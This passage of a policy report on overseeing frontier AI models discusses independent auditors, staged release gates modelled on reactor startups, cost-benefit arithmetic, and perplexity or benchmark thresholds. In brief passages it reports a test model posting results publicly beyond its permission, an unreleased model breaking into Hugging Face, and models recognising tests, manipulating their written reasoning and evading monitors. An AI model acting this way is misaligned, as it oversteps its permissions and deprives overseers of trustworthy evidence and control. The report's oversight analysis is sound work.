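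The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether they really were. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. The risk of losing a licence could make IVOs stricter, or it could make them list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make the important ones harder to find.

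The bill also gives a licensed IVO less reason to be careful, because nobody could sue it over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence. Supporters could reply that no firm would take the work if one mistake might bankrupt it.

Three changes could weaken the link between the auditor's income and the client's satisfaction. **The government could assign the auditor.** A random draw from the licensed firms would be safer than an official's choice, which a hostile administration could use against a company it disliked. **Developers could pay into a common fund** from which an agency paid the auditors. Reactor operators already pay annual fees to the NRC, which chooses the inspectors. The FRONTIER Act includes fees to cover the cost of registering large developers, and Congress could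 add similar fees for audits. **Developers could rotate auditors** every few years, so that no firm could expect to keep a client indefinitely. Frequent rotation would lose what auditors had learned, though, since METR needed eleven weeks to answer one question.

Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between the industry and the audit firms. They would create a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

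The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own capital, so it would have a strong reason to examine the developer carefully. This should work well for frequent, moderate harms, where insurers can learn from past claims. The argument is less convincing for a disaster that has never happened and might cost more than any insurer owns. Some insurers have already asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

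Supporters of IVOs make a good case against having government do the whole job. Like the developers, they argue that officials lack expertise and that fixed rules go out of date quickly, but they want private verifiers to set the technical standards. Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea as "regulatory markets", proposes that government set the outcomes and hold competing private regulators to them. Ball has argued for a similar system. Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the start of a competitive market in verification. Some in the industry found the earlier draft too strict, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

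The claim about expertise is plausible, given how little frontier experience Ball found in the administration. It supports using private experts, but someone other than the developer could choose them. Competition among auditors helps only if whoever they are trying to satisfy wants an accurate audit. When developers choose, an auditor can win business by being faster, cheaper or more lenient, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

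The outsiders who assessed Davis-Besse after its restart were also hired by the company, but the NRC reviewed their work and could shut the plant down again. An IVO hired by a developer could be useful under similar oversight, if the official who receives its reports has enough expert staff to notice a lenient one and can act before the danger is imminent.

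## Choosing who approves each expansion of a frontier model

Different parties can decide on different expansions of the same model. Darlington's operator needed an official's signature to exceed 35 percent power, and then decided for itself how to reach 100 percent. Similarly, a developer could open a model to its own staff by sending a notice, but need an official's consent before publishing the model's weights. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which expansions need consent and which need only a notice.

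### A procedure for the designer

1. **List the stages.** Include use inside the company, since an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. A new permission, such as acting on live computer systems, is a stage of its own even if the number of users stays the same.
2. **Write down what new harm each stage makes possible.** If a stage adds no new harm, it may not need a hold point.
3. **Ask whether the developer can undo the step**, how quickly, and what damage would remain afterwards.
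4. **Ask whether anyone can fix the passing criteria beforehand**, preferably as numbers, with a dated copy outside the company.
5. **Choose the form of release and name the decider.**

The third question is easy to answer too optimistically. In July 2026, OpenAI described how a model under internal test had posted its results on a public website, though it had permission to share them only with staff. The company promptly closed the post, but other people working on the same problem had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Nobody was harmed, but OpenAI could only withdraw the model's access, not undo what the model had already done.

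The answers to the third and fourth questions go a long way towards settling the fifth.

| | Criteria fixed beforehand | Criteria need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The step can be undone | Release by notice, with the test results attached | Release by notice and waiting period |
| The step can't be undone | Release by consent, after a quick check against the criteria | Release by consent, with refusal if the official is in doubt |

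If the criteria are numerical and the step is reversible, an outsider can check the developer's claim afterwards and order the model back a stage. If a result needs explaining, the developer can persuade itself that its explanation is right, so somebody else should review the explanation before the step. If the step is irreversible, an outsider can't undo it later, so they have to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

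Where release requires consent, one named official with legal authority should decide whether to give it, after reading reports from government testers and from auditors the developer did not choose. American law doesn't yet clearly give any official this power over frontier models. Until it does, a developer could give an outside body a blocking vote by contract, although the developer could let the contract lapse.

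The rule should also state when a waiting period starts, what happens if the decider doesn't reply, and which changes to the model cancel a consent.

### One invented model, from staff use to published weights

Suppose a developer with 400 million users has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The developer wants to give the model first to its staff, then to 20 vetted partners, then to 1 percent of its users, and then to all of them. Finally, it wants to publish the weights.

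| Stage | New harm | Can the developer undo it? | Can it fix criteria beforehand? | Release and decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | The model can reach the company's code and the internet | Mostly, within minutes | Yes, for isolation and monitoring | By notice, from the developer |
| Vetted partners | The model works on other organisations' systems | Mostly, within hours | Only partly | By notice and a 96-hour wait, from the developer unless the regulator objects |
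| 1 percent of users | Attackers can get access | Access yes, attacks no | Only partly | By consent, from a named official |
| All users | Rare faults become common | Yes, at some cost | Yes, from the rate of incidents at 1 percent | By notice, from the developer |
| Published weights | Anyone can strip out the safeguards | No | Hardly | By consent, from the same official |

**Staff use** needs only a notice because it produces evidence that the developer can't get any other way, much as engineers can't test some reactor equipment until there is fuel in the core. When limited staff use of its long-running model exposed new failures, OpenAI turned them into tests and built a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions rather than single ones. It then replayed some of the earlier tasks, found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and restored limited access.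 A regulator could not have obtained all this evidence before staff use. The notice should still include test results, which Southern Nuclear's letters from Vogtle left out.

**Partners** are few and known, so the developer can cut off access quickly. But deciding whether the staff-use record is good enough takes judgement, so the regulator gets time to read it.

The strictest gate before general release comes at 1 percent of users because the danger from a model does not always shrink with its number of users, whereas a reactor at 1 percent power can do far less harm than one at full power. Suppose 100 of the developer's 400 million users have the skill and desire to mount a serious cyberattack with the model's help. If the developer picks 1 percent of its users at random, the chance of including at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. One attacker may be enough to cause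 serious harm, so reviewers should examine the safeguards against misuse before this stage. The developer could also lower the risk by choosing customers whose identity it has checked instead of a random sample.

Accidents in ordinary use, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, grow roughly with the number of users, and a 1 percent trial is good at revealing them. Suppose the trial lasts two weeks without a serious incident. By a standard statistical rule, if nothing happens in *n* attempts, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Full release brings about 100 times as many attempts, so a clean trial is still compatible with up to about 300 serious incidents in the first two weeks of full release. If that is too many, the designer can add a stage at 10 percent, where an equally long clean trial would lower the figure to about 30.

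When the official consents to the 1 percent stage, they can therefore also approve the incident limit for the step to all users. If the trial stays within the limit, the developer sends its figures and goes ahead. Otherwise, the decision returns to the official. The developer's notice relies on an earlier outside review, as it did at Vogtle.

**Publishing the weights** is a separate decision, even if the hosted model has behaved well for months. That record depends partly on filters and monitoring that the developer runs on its own computers, and anyone who downloads the weights can use the model without them. The official would need evidence about how the model behaves with its safeguards removed.

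This scheme starts too late to prevent an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which took place during a security test. A complete rule would also require approval during training and testing, and that approval couldn't be based on the number of users.

### What four gates cost

There are four gates between the five stages, and the notice before staff use adds no waiting time. The table uses an illustrative cost to the developer of $10 million per day of delay.

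| Review at every gate | Total delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release by notice | None | None |
| 3 days, as for the last approval at Darlington 4 | 12 days | $120 million |
| 96 hours, as at Nine Mile Point 2 | 16 days | $160 million |
| 30 days, the maximum in the US order of June 2026 | 120 days | $1.2 billion |

Release by consent is faster here than a 96-hour waiting period only because Darlington's regulator had seen most of the evidence before the operator applied. The easiest way to shorten the delay is therefore to send the approver evidence as the tests produce it. This moves some of the work earlier, but somebody still has to pay for enough staff to do it.

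Thirty days at every gate adds up to about four months. If competitors catch up with a new model in that time, as in the earlier invented example, the developer would lose most of the model's commercial value. No company would accept this willingly, and a company forced to accept it might stop calling its changes new models.

The mixed scheme for the invented model costs much less. Before general release, it adds four days for the partners, three for the 1 percent stage if the official is as quick as Darlington's, and none for the step to all users. These seven days cost $70 million. The official could then take 30 days to review the release of the weights. This review is the longest because a mistake there is permanent and delay costs less once the hosted model is earning money. If each of those 30 days costs only $1 million, the whole scheme would cost $100 million, compared with $930 million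 for 30 days at every gate on the same assumptions.

### When an outside review pays for itself

A simple test compares the harm a review can be expected to prevent with the cost of waiting for it. The review pays when

*p × q × L > c × d*

where *p* is the chance that the developer wrongly passes a stage, *q* the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, *L* the loss if nobody does, *c* the cost of a day's delay and *d* the number of days.

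These figures are illustrative. If the developer wrongly passes 2 percent of stages, the reviewer catches half of these mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs $5 billion, a review saves 2 percent × 50 percent × $5 billion, or $50 million, on average. If the review costs $10 million a day, it breaks even at five days. A four-day review would therefore be worth its $40 million cost, but a 30-day review would cost $300 million, far more than it saves.

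A longer review would probably catch more mistakes. Suppose 30 days raised *q* from 50 to 80 percent. The extra 26 days would prevent another $30 million of expected harm but cost $260 million. The longer review could be worth its cost for published weights. If a mistake cost $50 billion because nobody could reverse it, and a day's delay cost $1 million, the same 26 days would prevent $300 million of expected harm for $26 million.

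The result is fragile because the four-day review is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1.6 percent, and nobody can tell whether a developer's chance of error on a new kind of model is 1 percent or 2. The test is more useful for comparing gates, since even without knowing either value, a designer may be confident that *L* is much larger for published weights than for staff use.

It also leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly holds back 5 percent of sound models for another 30 days each, the expected cost of every review rises by nearly $15 million, and the four-day review then costs more than it saves.

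*q* is the chance that the reviewer catches a mistake the developer has missed, so it can be much lower than the reviewer's general skill suggests. If both rely on the same tests, they will often miss the same things, as the NRC did when it relied on FirstEnergy's account of the Davis-Besse reactor lid. An independent measurement may therefore improve the review more than extra days spent on the developer's file.

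Like the reactor operator in the earlier example, a developer that counted only its own share of *L* would review too little. But delay can hurt the public too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that defenders have only a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems. A long hold before the partner stage would use up some of that time, so a designer might give defenders access first and wait longer before opening the model to everyone.

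The formula omits two more things that favour review. First, a developer that expects an outsider to read its evidence may prepare better evidence, which lowers *p* even if the reviewer never objects. Second, a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $50 million, but a society can absorb the smaller loss far more easily, especially if the larger one includes deaths. For a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, the formula isn't a good basis for a decision.

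### Where the comparison with reactors fails

**Most AI tests have no predicted result.** The peaking factor in the earlier example was a useful warning because engineers had predicted its value. An AI developer usually has only a threshold to compare a result with. Pachocki writes that OpenAI tries to make testable predictions, but that its large training runs "are experiments" whose results sometimes surprise the researchers. Results also become harder to interpret as models grow more capable. A model could score well below a danger threshold without its developer knowing why.

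A rule could require the developer to write down a forecast before each important test and to explain any large error, even if the model proved safer than forecast. The forecasts would often be poor at first, but the record would show officials how well the developer understood its models. The developer should also forecast abilities that are hard to score. According to Pachocki, current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, so a file full of precise numbers may omit the abilities that matter most.

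**A model may recognise that it is being tested.** Unlike a coolant pump, it might then behave well in the test and differently in use. OpenAI has relied on reading models' written reasoning to detect this. Pachocki says the method is becoming less dependable, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

Records of ordinary work are therefore valuable evidence, and a model probably finds a replay of them harder to recognise than an artificial test. But OpenAI warns that a model may not repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and staff can't perfectly reconstruct the original situation. A single replay without misbehaviour may be luck, so reviewers should ask for several.

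**Nobody can recall published weights.** In every nuclear arrangement compared here, the regulator can order a shutdown, and operators can stop the reactor even after first criticality. A regulator that finds a fault in a model after its weights are published can order the developer to take them down, but the order won't delete the copies on other people's computers. Releasing weights by notice would therefore be reckless, even for a developer with an excellent record.

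**No licence review comes before an AI developer's notice.** Southern Nuclear's notices followed years of NRC review. An AI rule that copied only the notices would be far weaker than the Vogtle licence, even if it used the same words.

The missing review could take place before the model exists. An official would approve the developer's test methods, the membership of its review panel and its procedure for handling a missed criterion. Later notices would have to follow the approved plan. Since one approval could cover several models, this would add little delay to each. Pachocki's proposal is broader. He wants today's voluntary company frameworks to become mandatory safety standards for continued development, and suggests third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He doesn't choose between the three, though they would have very different powers over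 a company that refused to comply.

### Perplexity as a substitute for reactor power

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI models. This measure might fill the role that power has in a reactor startup.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

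*log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n*

For example, suppose a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had picked at random among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because developers usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

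OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main results.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
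| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects but has not yet seen |

If these are natural logarithms for each token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, and the model at 0.76 about 47 percent. Small differences in the score can therefore accompany large differences in ability, so a limit would need precise measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen data to test on. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, who says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A hold point at 0.70 would be a reasonable place to stop and check the model, but nobody knows that 0.70 is safe and 0.68 isn't.

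*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which developers could each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In this report's terms, each limit is a hold point, and the developer passes it by internal release unless an outsider judges whether the monitoring is good enough.

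OpenAI's leaders then made limits of this kind part of a wider plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, summarises its principles as evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. In a piece of the same title, Downes (2026) dismisses this as a fancy way of having no limits. His criticism is too harsh if somebody can refuse to raise a limit, but fair if the company that wants to cross that limit can always revise it.

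### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He objected mainly that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that now produces much of a model's ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison Kaplan drew from OpenAI's figures using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

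| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same problem on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. A safety limit needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss gives only a lower bound.

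A limit on loss could also lead developers to train smaller base models and rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries developers could spend the pause finding better training methods, then cross the next limit faster once the pause was lifted. A reactor startup doesn't have this problem, because the operator can't redesign the core while waiting at 50 percent power.

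Outsiders can't compare the companies' scores either, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Regulators could fix this by testing every model on the same secret set of texts and correcting for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Some distortion would still remain. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a mathematical study from January 2026, finds that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because it penalises confident mistakes.

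For example, suppose one model picks the right answer 95 times in 100 with near certainty, but in the other five cases gives the correct answer only a one-in-a-million chance. Its log-perplexity is about 0.69. A second model is right 90 times in 100, and gives the correct answer a 90 percent chance when it is right and a 10 percent chance when it is wrong. Its log-perplexity is about 0.33, so the less accurate model looks much better by this measure.

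Perplexity still has some use despite these objections. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that following the scores of one company's models over time is still informative. Developers can also measure loss before the later training, so the measurement could trigger a review before a model has learned to act as an agent. That would help provide the gate that the five-stage scheme lacks.

### Other measures, and what each could decide

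Computing power is easier to measure in advance, but it has become a poor guide. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. These included models that advanced the frontier, which a threshold at that figure would have missed.

Benchmark indexes do capture gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. But the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154, with a plausible range from about 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could be sure whether the model was above or below a limit of 155. The rule's designer would have to decide beforehand whether to count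 the best estimate or the top of the range, and the top is safer.

Kaplan would combine three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants auditors inside the companies to check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measurements of how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

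These cover more than perplexity does, but some are hard to measure. When METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. An estimate like that can give an official reason to look more closely, but it can't serve as a criterion for approval.

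None of the capability measures can do everything that percent of rated power does in a reactor startup. A finished model has the same perplexity and benchmark score whether 500 employees or 400 million people use it. These measures are more like a reactor's size than how hard it is running. A rule could use them to decide which models need official consent, and use the number of users, permissions and copies of the weights to decide when each consent is due.
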